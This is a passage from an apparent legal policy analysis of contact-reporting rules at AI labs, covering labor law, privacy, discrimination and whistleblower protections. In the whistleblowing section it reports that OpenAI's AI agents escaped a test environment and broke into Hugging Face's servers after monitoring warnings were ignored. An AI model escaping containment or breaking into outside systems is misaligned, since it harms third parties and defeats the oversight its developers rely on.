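The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such actions. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make and carry out company policy. A research director is therefore probably not covered, while a senior scientist who only mentors colleagues probably is. Most of the engineers who can move a lab's model weights would be covered too, since the act protects highly paid professionals.

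### The Stericycle test

A workplace rule can violate the National Labor Relations Act even if the employer never enforces it. The current test for whether a rule is lawful comes from the NLRB's 2023 decision in *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628*, a case about a company's rules on personal conduct, conflicts of interest and the confidentiality of harassment complaints.

The NLRB's general counsel, who prosecutes these cases, must prove that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of acting with colleagues. If that employee could reasonably read the rule as a threat, the Board presumes it unlawful, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable and the employer meant no harm. The employer can then rebut this presumption by proving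 that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not serve.

A rule is unlawful regardless of this analysis if it expressly restricts section 7 activity or if the employer adopted it in response to such activity. A lab that introduced contact reporting the week after its engineers began to organize would have trouble defending the timing.

Under the earlier test, from a 2017 case about Boeing, the Board treated some kinds of rules as always lawful, including bans on outside employment and requirements to keep workplace investigations confidential. A lab might want both kinds of rule alongside a reporting duty, and under *Stericycle* it would have to justify the wording of each.

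### Whether the Board has changed the test

The Board does not appear to have overruled *Stericycle* as of the end of October 2026, but it may do so soon. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked it to in a case about Honeywell's work rules. In August, she told regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law in the meantime (Carey 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*). The law firm Fisher Phillips warns in *Employers Still Need to Follow NLRB's Strict Handbook Rules* that the NLRB's judges still treat *Stericycle* as binding.

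The Board's Republican majority has started to overturn earlier decisions. In September it reversed a precedent that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. In October it upheld Tesla's restrictions on employees' use of company technology, but it relied on a 2019 ruling to do so, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. In *A New NLRB Majority*, the law firm Taft predicts a more lenient test for work rules but is unsure whether the Board will return to the one from the Boeing case.

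Employees can't sue under the act, so they depend on the general counsel to bring a case, and enforcement has already loosened. In February, Carey (2026) told regional offices in *Case Handling Guidance* to focus on obvious violations, such as a ban on discussing wages, and not to pursue a rule merely because it is vague. The offices must also consider the employer's industry and business reasons. If an employer agrees to change or drop a rule it has never enforced, the office should try to settle.

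A lab with a badly worded rule therefore runs little risk of prosecution today. But a later general counsel could take a different view, and employees could challenge the rule years after the lab adopted it if it were still in the handbook. A lab that punished someone under the rule for talking to a union organizer would probably lose under any version of the test.

### Two draft rules

The first draft is the kind of sentence a security team might write in an afternoon:

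> Report any outside party who asks about your work.

An employee could reasonably read a requirement to report suspicious contacts as covering a union organizer who asks about her hours, a friend at another lab who asks what her team earns, or a journalist writing about working conditions. If she had to tell her employer about each of these conversations, she might avoid having them. The NLRB has ruled against employers that invited staff to report colleagues who pressed them to support a union, because such reports can help an employer identify the organizers.

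The lab could show a substantial interest in stopping espionage but would struggle to show that it needed a rule this broad. In *Stericycle*, the Board cited a federal appeals court ruling against Cintas over its broad confidentiality rule. The court thought a narrower rule would have protected the company's confidential information without interfering with employees' rights.

A second draft is limited to defined secrets:

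> Report any attempt by someone without authorization to obtain model weights, unpublished training methods, or passwords and keys for company systems.

Few employees would think this draft rule covered a conversation about pay. If one did, the lab could show that the rule protects only specific assets and that a narrower version would leave some of them exposed. The rule would probably survive under *Stericycle*, and even more easily under the 2017 *Boeing* test. According to the NLRB's announcement of the *Boeing* decision, the Board upheld the company's ban on cameras, which Boeing had defended partly by pointing to its classified work.

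Small additions could bring the problem back. If the list of secrets ended with "and other confidential information", staff might think it included salaries. Security guidance often treats questions about coworkers as a warning sign, but organizers also ask for coworkers' names, job titles and phone numbers. A lab could instead require staff to report questions about who holds the keys to a system or how to get past its controls.

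### Off-duty conduct and politics

Several states have laws that protect what employees do in their own time. These laws mainly restrict employers from punishing employees for an activity, so they apply more clearly to a ban on foreign friendships than to a duty to report them.

California's labor commissioner can pursue lost wages for someone whose employer dismissed, suspended or demoted them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace. In the case of Robert Barbee, the sales manager who hid a relationship with a subordinate, the California Court of Appeal held that this provision only lets the commissioner enforce rights employees already have and creates no new ones. A researcher who objected to reporting her friendships would therefore have to rely on another right, such as privacy.

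California's protection for political activity is stronger. An employer may not adopt a rule that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that controls or tends to control their political activities or affiliations. A duty to disclose could fall under "tends to control." For example, a researcher from Hong Kong who attends meetings of an exiled democracy group in San Francisco might stop going if her lab required her to report every meeting with a foreign political organization. The lab could avoid most of this risk by exempting political activity unless someone asks for secrets or makes a threat.

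New York law lists specific lawful activities outside work for which an employer may not dismiss, refuse to hire or discriminate against someone. They include campaigning for a candidate, raising money for a political advocacy group, and unpaid recreation such as sports or hobbies. Paid consulting does not count as recreation. New York courts have generally refused to count dating as recreation either, beginning with a 1995 case in which Walmart had dismissed two employees over their relationship.

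The New York law also has an exception for activities that create a material conflict of interest related to the employer's trade secrets or proprietary information. A lab could use this exception against a researcher who discussed training methods at a chess club, but probably not against one who only played chess there with a foreign diplomat.

Neither state's off-duty law expressly forbids employers from asking about these activities. If a lab in New York dismissed a researcher for failing to report the diplomat, it would argue that it had punished the failure to report, not the chess. A court might accept this if the lab routinely took no action against employees who reported such contacts, but it would be more skeptical if the lab usually removed them from their projects.

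Another California law generally bars employers from requiring staff to divulge their personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include private emails and text messages. It makes an exception for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking. That exception might not cover a recruiter's message, since a researcher does nothing wrong by receiving one. A lab can ask her to describe the message in her own words, and she can volunteer the message itself, but the lab should be careful about requiring her to forward it from a personal account.

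### California's constitutional right to privacy

California voters added privacy to the state constitution's list of inalienable rights in 1972. In the ballot argument, the measure's supporters warned about businesses collecting unnecessary information, or gathering information for one purpose and using it for another. Unlike most US constitutional rights, this one binds private companies.

The California Supreme Court set out the test in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994). Student athletes at Stanford had challenged a drug-testing program in which monitors watched them produce urine samples. The court held that a person who claims a violation must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that interest.

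The defendant can still win by showing that the invasion is justified by a legitimate competing interest. The plaintiff can answer that safeguards or less intrusive methods would have served the same interest. In *Hill* the court sided with the association because it found that athletes expect less privacy about their bodies than most people do, and that these athletes had received notice and could choose whether to compete.

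A duty to report an attempt to obtain secrets would probably pass this test easily, because the report is mainly about a stranger's conduct and the employer has a strong interest in it. A duty to report a romantic partner is harder to defend, because people normally expect privacy in such relationships. The lab would have to explain how knowing the partner's name and nationality would help protect its models. It could do this more convincingly for an engineer with access to the weights than for a payroll clerk, so a duty to answer questions about foreign ties would be easier to defend if it were tiered by access.

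The court also indicated in *Hill* that an obvious invasion of an interest fundamental to personal autonomy, such as the freedom to pursue consensual family relationships, would need a compelling justification. Requiring a researcher to report her engagement does not forbid the marriage. But if she knew that the lab took everyone who reported a Chinese fiancé off sensitive work, she could argue that the rule pressured her choice of husband.

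Advance notice helps a lab's legal position, but less with existing staff than it did with the athletes, because an employee who learns of a new rule after five years in the job can avoid it only by giving up her income. The lab can strengthen its position by limiting how it uses and shares the information. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had secretly installed a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The California Supreme Court agreed that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office, but it ruled for the employer, partly because few people had access to the camera and it operated after the women had gone home.

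### Access to contact reports and their deletion

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and since January 2023 it has given employees the same rights as customers. A lab must tell employees, before or when it collects a contact report, what kinds of information it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the information. It may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Citizenship and immigration status count as sensitive information, which brings additional duties.

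The employee can later ask for a copy of her information. This may include the security team's conclusions about her, such as a note calling her a "possible recruitment target", because the state's attorney general has treated inferences about a person as personal information. The lab can withhold trade secrets and protect the rights of other people mentioned in the file.

An employee can ask the lab to correct or delete information about her. But the right to deletion covers only information that the lab collected from her, and the lab can refuse if it reasonably needs the information for security. The lab would have a good reason to keep a report about a fake consultancy that was still contacting her colleagues, but a weaker reason to keep one about a boyfriend she left three years ago.

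Californians whom employees report also have rights. A researcher's fiancé, for example, could ask the lab what information it holds about him, but he would have no clear right to make the lab delete it, because it came from the researcher rather than from him. A rule on foreign ties would create files about many people who never agreed to this and may not know that the files exist.

Employees generally can't sue a lab for refusing these requests. They can complain to the state's privacy agency or the attorney general, either of which can seek penalties.

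### Outside checks on what employees report

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports that an employer buys from an outside firm about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must give written notice of the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. An employee can sue over a violation for her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

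The act does not cover an employee's own account of a contact. If an engineer reports that a man named Daniel offered her $2,000 for an essay, the lab can read her report, question her and search its own email logs. It can probably also pay a firm to find out who owns Daniel's company, since that is research on a business. But if it pays the firm to find out whether the engineer has other foreign contacts, it needs her permission.

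An exception allows an employer that suspects someone of misconduct to commission a report without telling the person first. A written contact-reporting duty would help a lab use this exception, because an engineer who accepted a foreign firm's payment and kept quiet might not otherwise have broken any rule. If the lab has such a duty, evidence of the payment gives it grounds to suspect misconduct and to investigate without warning him. The exception would not cover a routine check on everyone with relatives in China, because having relatives there isn't misconduct.

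### Whether Congress should override the California act

Lyons wants Congress to override the act because he thinks it in effect prevents the foreign-influence checks he proposes. He argues that companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. A real agent who saw the assessment would learn what the lab knew and perhaps how it found out. His proposal covers technology companies' employees in general, not only those in sensitive jobs.

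Lyons overstates the obstacle. The act allows foreign-influence checks with the employee's consent, and secret ones when the employer already suspects misconduct. Overriding the act would still leave some notice requirements, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to get permission before it buys a background report, and to provide a copy before it rejects or dismisses someone because of it. The federal law exempts some investigations of suspected misconduct and of compliance with an employer's existing written policies, so a lab with a written reporting rule might gain more from Lyons's proposal than a lab without one.

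Just Security suggests a narrower override, in which Congress would set aside only the procedural requirements of the California act and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. It also suggests that the government do the checking and only advise the lab, which would keep an intelligence source's identity from both the lab and the employee.

The best argument for keeping the protections is that background checks contain mistakes, which the subject is often best able to notice. Many Chinese names become identical when written in the Roman alphabet. An investigator could easily confuse a lab's researcher with someone at a Chinese military university whose name is spelled the same way, and the researcher could correct the mistake in minutes if she saw the report. Clearance applicants get a chance to answer unfavorable information, but an employee of a private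 lab would have no such right without these protections.

The narrower override has the same weakness, since it would remove the safeguard in the jobs where an error would harm an employee most. Congress could reduce the harm by letting companies withhold sources and methods while requiring them to tell the employee the main facts. She would then know that the lab believed she had studied at the military university, but not who had told the lab.

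### A rule that would be easier to defend

A lab that wanted to reduce its legal risk in the United States could adopt something like this:

> Report any attempt by an unauthorized person to obtain model weights, unpublished training methods, or passwords and keys for company systems. Describe what happened in your own words. You do not have to hand over personal messages. Do not report conversations about pay, working conditions, unions or politics unless the person also tried to obtain one of these secrets. Only the security team will read your report, and they will use it only to investigate the attempt and warn colleagues. They will remove your name after 12 months unless an investigation or legal claim is still open.

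The rule instructs employees not to report certain conversations because, if those reports were optional, a nervous employee might file them anyway and give the lab a record of who had spoken to a union.

If the lab also wants employees to report foreign ties, it should put that requirement in a separate rule for a short list of jobs and record why each job is on the list. A court could then reject the questions about partners and friends but leave the duty to report approaches in place.

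## Discrimination by national origin or citizenship

Questions about foreign ties can also expose a lab to discrimination claims, because the employees with the most foreign relatives and friends are usually immigrants. Whether a claim succeeds depends partly on which characteristic the lab's rule singles out, since US law distinguishes between characteristics that people often confuse, such as national origin and citizenship.

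Suppose an engineer was born in Shanghai to ethnic Korean parents, became a Canadian citizen and now lives in San Jose on a green card. Her nationality is Canadian. Her citizenship status (her standing under US immigration law) is lawful permanent resident. Her national origin is Chinese because she was born in China, her ancestry is Korean, and her race is Asian. A rule for "Chinese nationals" would not apply to her, but a rule for "staff from China" might.

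### What each law covers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, firing, pay or other terms of employment because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It does not list citizenship among these grounds. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire noncitizens violates Title VII only if the purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

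42 U.S.C. § 1981 guarantees everyone an equal right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. The Supreme Court has read it to cover race and ancestry. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, also applies it to citizenship, and in 2024 it let a naturalized American sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders. An employee must prove intentional discrimination, but damages have no cap, whereas Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per employee, even at the largest companies.

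Section 1324b of the immigration law forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, firing and recruiting. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not people on work visas. The section probably wouldn't cover a reporting duty alone. But if a lab fired a green-card holder for breaking a rule that bound only noncitizens, she could argue that the lab fired her because of her citizenship status.

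California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bars employers from discriminating by race, ancestry or national origin. State regulations define national origin to include marriage to or association with people of a particular origin. An American-born engineer who lost a project because his wife is Chinese would therefore have a clear basis for a claim.

| Characteristic | Title VII | Section 1981 | Section 1324b | California's act |
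|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Only if it stands in for national origin | Unsettled | No | Only if it stands in for national origin |
| Citizenship status | Only if it stands in for national origin | Yes, in California | Yes, in hiring, firing and recruiting | Yes, under rules on immigration status |
| National origin | Yes | Not by itself | Only at very small employers | Yes |
| Ancestry | Yes, as national origin | Yes | No | Yes |
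| Race | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### A rule that names one group

The most obvious form of discrimination would be a rule that "employees who are Chinese nationals must report all foreign contacts." Title VII does not cover discrimination by citizenship, but a rule that binds Chinese citizens and exempts French ones looks much more like discrimination by national origin than the policy in the 1973 case, which excluded all noncitizens. A rule for everyone born in China would be even worse because it would also bind naturalized Americans.

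The lab could not defend either rule as a business necessity, because the U.S. Code bars that defense when the discrimination is intentional. Title VII allows an employer to hire by national origin when the job requires it, but courts read this exception narrowly. A lab that already requires two people to approve every operation on its weights would struggle to show that nobody born in China could safely be one of the two.

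A reporting rule may depend on the contact's nationality rather than the employee's. If every employee must report Chinese friends, the wording treats employees of all origins alike, so the legal risk comes from how the rule affects employees of different origins in practice.

### A rule that burdens one group more

This kind of claim, called disparate impact, does not require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies disparate impact to national origin as it does to race.

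Suppose a lab has 1,000 immigrant employees and 2,000 born in the United States. Under a ties rule, everyone must report foreign relatives and close foreign friends. Immigrants average eight such ties each, and US-born employees average 0.5. The security team judges every report by the same standard and suspends access after 2 percent of them, each time for a different person. Under an approaches rule, immigrants file an average of 1.2 reports each and US-born employees file one.

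| Rule | Group | Reports | Employees suspended | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Immigrants | 8,000 | 160 | 16% |
| Ties | US-born | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Approaches | Immigrants | 1,200 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Approaches | US-born | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

Under the ties rule, immigrants are 16 times as likely to lose access, even though nobody on the security team is biased. If they had only four ties each, they would still be eight times as likely to lose it. In a real case, an employee would normally have to compare people of a particular origin, such as Chinese staff, with everyone else.

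A disparate-impact claim has three steps. The employee must first show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The lab must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the lab does so, the employee can still win by showing that the lab refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal effects.

At the second step, as with a privacy claim, the lab could best defend a ties rule for the people who can copy its weights. At the third step, the employee would propose the approaches rule as an alternative. The lab could reply that this rule is less effective because it would miss a risky relationship until someone asked for secrets. That reply has some force, but the lab would need evidence that knowing about relationships had helped it, and no lab has published any.

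### Unequal follow-up

A lab can also discriminate in how it applies a neutral rule. Suppose two engineers with the same access each forget to report a $500 consulting offer from the same firm. The lab sends a reminder to the one born in Ohio, but suspends the one born in Wuhan and searches his laptop. The suspended engineer could sue for intentional discrimination. Under Title VII, he would need to show only that his national origin was a motivating factor, even if the lab also had other reasons.

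A lab couldn't avoid a discrimination claim by moving an employee to another project at the same pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an employee can challenge a discriminatory transfer if it causes some harm to the terms of the job, even if that harm isn't significant.

### The national-security exceptions

Section 703(g) of Title VII lets an employer dismiss or refuse to hire someone who has not met a national-security requirement for holding the job or entering the workplace. The requirement must be imposed under a security program based on a federal statute or executive order.

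A lab's own reporting rule meets neither condition, however serious the threat, because the government did not impose it. Section 703(g) also covers only hiring and dismissal, so it would not excuse a lab that required reports only from Chinese-born staff or cut off their access.

The immigration law has a similar exception, which lets an employer treat people differently by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) gives no such exception for national origin. It also explains that the main US export rules set no hiring requirements, so a company can't cite them to reserve jobs for citizens. California's act has an exception for federal and state security regulations, but it doesn't cover rules in a private handbook.

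NSPM-11 doesn't change this, since the White House only offers labs help with vetting. The memorandum also orders agencies to write baseline AI security practices, but these are for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies with national-security roles. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so outsiders can't rule out a requirement. A lab could rely on such a requirement only if it applied to the lab's own jobs.

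A contract could change the rules for some staff. If a lab took on classified work, it could refuse classified jobs to people who could not get a clearance, and SEAD 3 would require the cleared staff to report foreign contacts. These rules would not extend to the rest of the company. If an unclassified contract required US citizens for a project, the lab could exclude noncitizens from that project, but it still could not treat a citizen born in Shanghai differently from one born in Ohio.

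Export licensing is a harder case. A lab may need a license before it shares controlled technology with foreign staff, and Just Security notes that Chinese nationals have no equivalent of the license exceptions for citizens of partner countries. A lab may have to keep a Chinese engineer away from controlled work while it applies for her license. The government can attach conditions to the license, and if one of them required her to report foreign contacts, the lab would have a much better defense against a discrimination claim than if it had imposed the requirement itself.

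Officials considered barring foreign staff at US labs from the most capable models but left the idea out of a June 2026 executive order because industry objected, according to press reporting that Just Security cites. A future order with that restriction could give labs the legal cover that NSPM-11 does not.

### Employers who misread export rules

Several companies have paid penalties for treating immigrants differently because they assumed security rules allowed it. General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department. Until at least September 2021, it had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Export rules treat green-card holders as "U.S. persons", who need no license, so the company had no reason to demand the passport. It had also combined its export checks with the separate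 process for confirming that new staff may work in the country.

Aero Precision, a gun maker in Washington state, screened out refugees and people with asylum for several months in 2020, although arms-export rules give them the same access rights as citizens. It settled with the Justice Department and agreed to training and monitoring. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 after a similar mistake, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*.

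The Justice Department continued this work after the change of administration in 2025, though it dropped a similar case against SpaceX that February. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes an investigation of a Miami manufacturer and distributor whose export-control practices could have led to violations. The company agreed in March 2026 to correct its descriptions of who counts as a U.S. person. The department now puts much of its effort into pursuing employers who favor visa holders over American workers, and it has announced eight settlements in that campaign since 2025.

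None of these cases involved a contact-reporting duty, and the penalties would be trivial for a frontier lab. But a security team that copied a clearance questionnaire could easily repeat General Motors' mistake by demanding foreign passports from staff who need no export license. The Justice Department's fact sheet advises companies to ask for proof of status only in jobs that involve controlled items, and to explain why they are asking.

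### The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases

The government has largely stopped pursuing employers over rules that have unequal effects but no discriminatory purpose. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these "disparate-impact" cases low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee raised the decision in a letter to the EEOC's chair.

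The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks are presumed to be related to the job, and the employee must produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. A lab could defend almost any rule about foreign ties under that standard.

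But the opinion does not bind courts. It binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In a reply summarized by Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also argue that Supreme Court precedent still allows these claims.

In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency does not appear to have finalized the withdrawal. The same month, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over race in middle school admissions, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the ruling could affect employment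 law.

For now, employees can still bring these claims themselves. The June opinion left private suits and state law intact, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employee must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the agency declines to investigate. California can also enforce its own act. A Supreme Court ruling that only narrowed Title VII would leave that act unchanged, but a ruling on constitutional grounds could threaten it too.

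A lab in California would therefore be unwise to treat weak federal enforcement as a reason to adopt a broad rule on foreign ties. The federal retreat also does not protect a lab that deliberately singles out Chinese staff.

### Pressure from China and suspicion by origin

Some people think a lab would be negligent to ignore origin, because the Chinese government targets people based on it. Senators Grassley and Banks cite an April 2025 report, apparently Gladstone AI's, in their letter asking labs to count their Chinese nationals. According to the report, targeting ethnic Chinese people is national policy for China's Ministry of State Security. The report also describes intimidation of Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and says that those with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable.

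Gladstone's anonymous interviews can't show how common such pressure is at labs, but the basic claim is credible, because an official who can stop an engineer's brother from leaving the country has leverage over that engineer that he doesn't have over colleagues without family there.

This does not mean that a lab should watch people by origin. Suppose 600 of a lab's 3,000 employees were born in China, outsiders approach 30 employees a year, and each Chinese-born employee is four times as likely to be approached as each of the other employees. Outsiders would then approach 15 Chinese-born employees and 15 others. A rule covering only Chinese-born employees would miss half of the approaches, and each year 585 of the 600 people it covered would have nothing to report. It would also have missed the former Army pilot Moinian and the Saudi ties that prosecutors describe at OpenAI.

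Suspicion based on national origin has also harmed innocent people. Sherry Chen, a naturalized American born in China, forecast floods for the National Weather Service. In 2012 she visited Beijing and met a former classmate who had become a vice minister, and he asked how the United States pays for dam repairs. After returning home, she asked a federal colleague for information, and the colleague reported her to security officials. The FBI arrested her in October 2014. Prosecutors dropped all the charges five months later, but the Commerce Department still fired her. In 2022 the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

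Most contact-reporting rules would have covered Chen's meeting with the vice minister, and asking her about it would have been reasonable. The harm came from what officials did next, so her case is more a reason to control how a lab follows up on reports than a reason not to require them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. China pressures people through their relatives and property in China and their travel there, and an American doesn't have these ties merely because her great-grandparents came from Guangdong. If a lab asks every employee whether anyone has threatened a relative or offered money for secrets, it addresses that pressure directly and also covers staff with family in Iran or Russia.

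### Wording, audits and protection

Conduct-based wording removes the first kind of discrimination and, as the figures for the approaches rule suggest, most of the second. It does little about unequal follow-up, because the security team still decides which reports to take seriously. The lab could give the team an instruction such as this:

A lab should decide whether to investigate based on what the contact asked for, offered or threatened, and on what the employee can access. It should not consider the employee's name, accent, birthplace, citizenship or ancestry. If an export license requires the lab to consider citizenship, it should record which license.

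A lab could also remove employees' names from reports before anyone decides which to pursue, and have someone outside the security team audit the results. Suppose that in one year 80 employees of Chinese origin and 120 others report similar offers of money. The team investigates 24 of the 80 (30 percent) and 12 of the 120 (10 percent). If origin played no part, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The auditor would then read the files to check whether the offers were in fact similar.

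With only 20 reports, even a large gap between groups could easily be due to chance, so a small lab would have to rely on reading the files. The audit also requires data on employees' origins, which the lab should collect only from employees who volunteer it and should keep from the investigators.

A lab that finds a gap between national-origin groups can drop a weak reason for opening investigations or reopen a decision that looks biased. It should not start investigating more Danes to even out the figures, because choosing whom to investigate by origin is itself intentional discrimination.

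Employees who report a threat need the same protections as under a good voluntary scheme, whatever their background. These include continued pay and a date for reviewing any loss of access. A British engineer being blackmailed over gambling debts should get the same treatment as a Chinese engineer whose parents the police have visited.

The lab should also promise to keep sponsoring staff who are on work visas. An engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If she expects to lose her job for making a report, she may also expect to end up back within reach of the officials who are threatening her family.

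## Conflict with protected whistleblowing

The law protects employees who talk to some of the outsiders who ask about a lab's work. If a lab required staff to report every outsider who asks about their work, engineers would have to tell the lab if they answered questions from the California attorney general's office, briefed a congressional aide, met a union organizer, spoke to a reporter or helped an outside safety evaluator. A rule meant to catch spies would therefore give the security team a list of the employees most likely to expose the lab's failings.

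Officials often depend on whistleblowers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), 20 House Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the company left those warnings out of its August reply to Congress. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given outside auditors data on only one week of the agents' operation.

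A rule limited to attempts to obtain weights, training methods or keys would avoid most of this conflict. Some would remain, because an official who suspects that a lab's security is weak will want to know who holds the keys, as a spy would.

### California law

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, protects disclosures by "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated the state's AI transparency law. The statute's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covered employees may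 report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. A lab may not adopt a rule that prevents these disclosures, or retaliate against someone for making one.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects all employees in the state, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. They may tell a government agency, a public body that is holding an inquiry, a supervisor or a colleague who can correct the problem. The section still allows employers to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who runs a lab's storage systems and notices a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no protection under either statute.

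Neither statute mentions a duty to report a conversation after it has happened. A lab could argue that such a duty doesn't prevent anyone from calling the attorney general. That argument would weaken once the lab fired someone for not reporting a call, because the call and the failure to report it are closely connected. Under section 1102.5, the employee has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the firing. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

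A lab also has a selfish reason not to want these reports. A researcher who has called a regulator will struggle to argue that her manager fired her for it if he didn't know about the call. Once the lab has her report on file, it may have to defend every poor review it gives her afterwards.

### Federal law

The strictest relevant rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17. It forbids any action to "impede" someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, such as a lab lying to investors about its security measures. The rule also applies to private companies.

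The SEC has penalized companies under its rule against impeding whistleblowers even when they had not stopped anyone from talking. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed their interviews without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced. A year later BlueLinx, which distributes building products, paid $265,000 over severance agreements, some of which required departing employees to notify the company's lawyers before disclosing confidential information, with no exception for the SEC. The SEC objected that employees had to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. A contact-reporting rule without an exemption for whistleblowing would force a similar choice, although the employee would usually notify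 the lab after the conversation rather than before it.

In 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI interfered with protected whistleblowing, and five senators asked the company about employee agreements that may have discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

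Another federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), makes an employee immune from trade secret claims if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal, but it does not protect her job. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under federal trade secret law, so a lab should mention the immunity in any reporting rule that covers confidential information.

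The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Grassley, who also pressed the labs about Chinese espionage, introduced it in 2025 with bipartisan support. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect employees who tell the government or their company about substantial and specific dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let a foreign country steal weights or algorithmic secrets. No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, so a lab could not use a contact-reporting rule to limit them. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

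### Europe and the press

The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection from August 2026. The directive protects people who report within the company or to an authority. Whoever receives the report must keep the reporter's identity confidential, and member states must penalize anyone who hinders reporting. A lab that required its staff in Dublin to tell the security team about calls to a regulator would undermine that confidentiality.

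The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent danger.

American employees have far less protection when they talk to journalists. None of the California and federal protections described above names the press as a recipient, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not cover disclosures to the media. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper, holding that the federal law protecting corporate whistleblowers did not cover leaks to the media. The main exception is that labor law often protects employees who talk to reporters about their working conditions.

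In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs to agree not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A lab could still lawfully require employees to report many press contacts, but employees who knew it kept a list of these contacts would be less likely to trust it with reports about spies.

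### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

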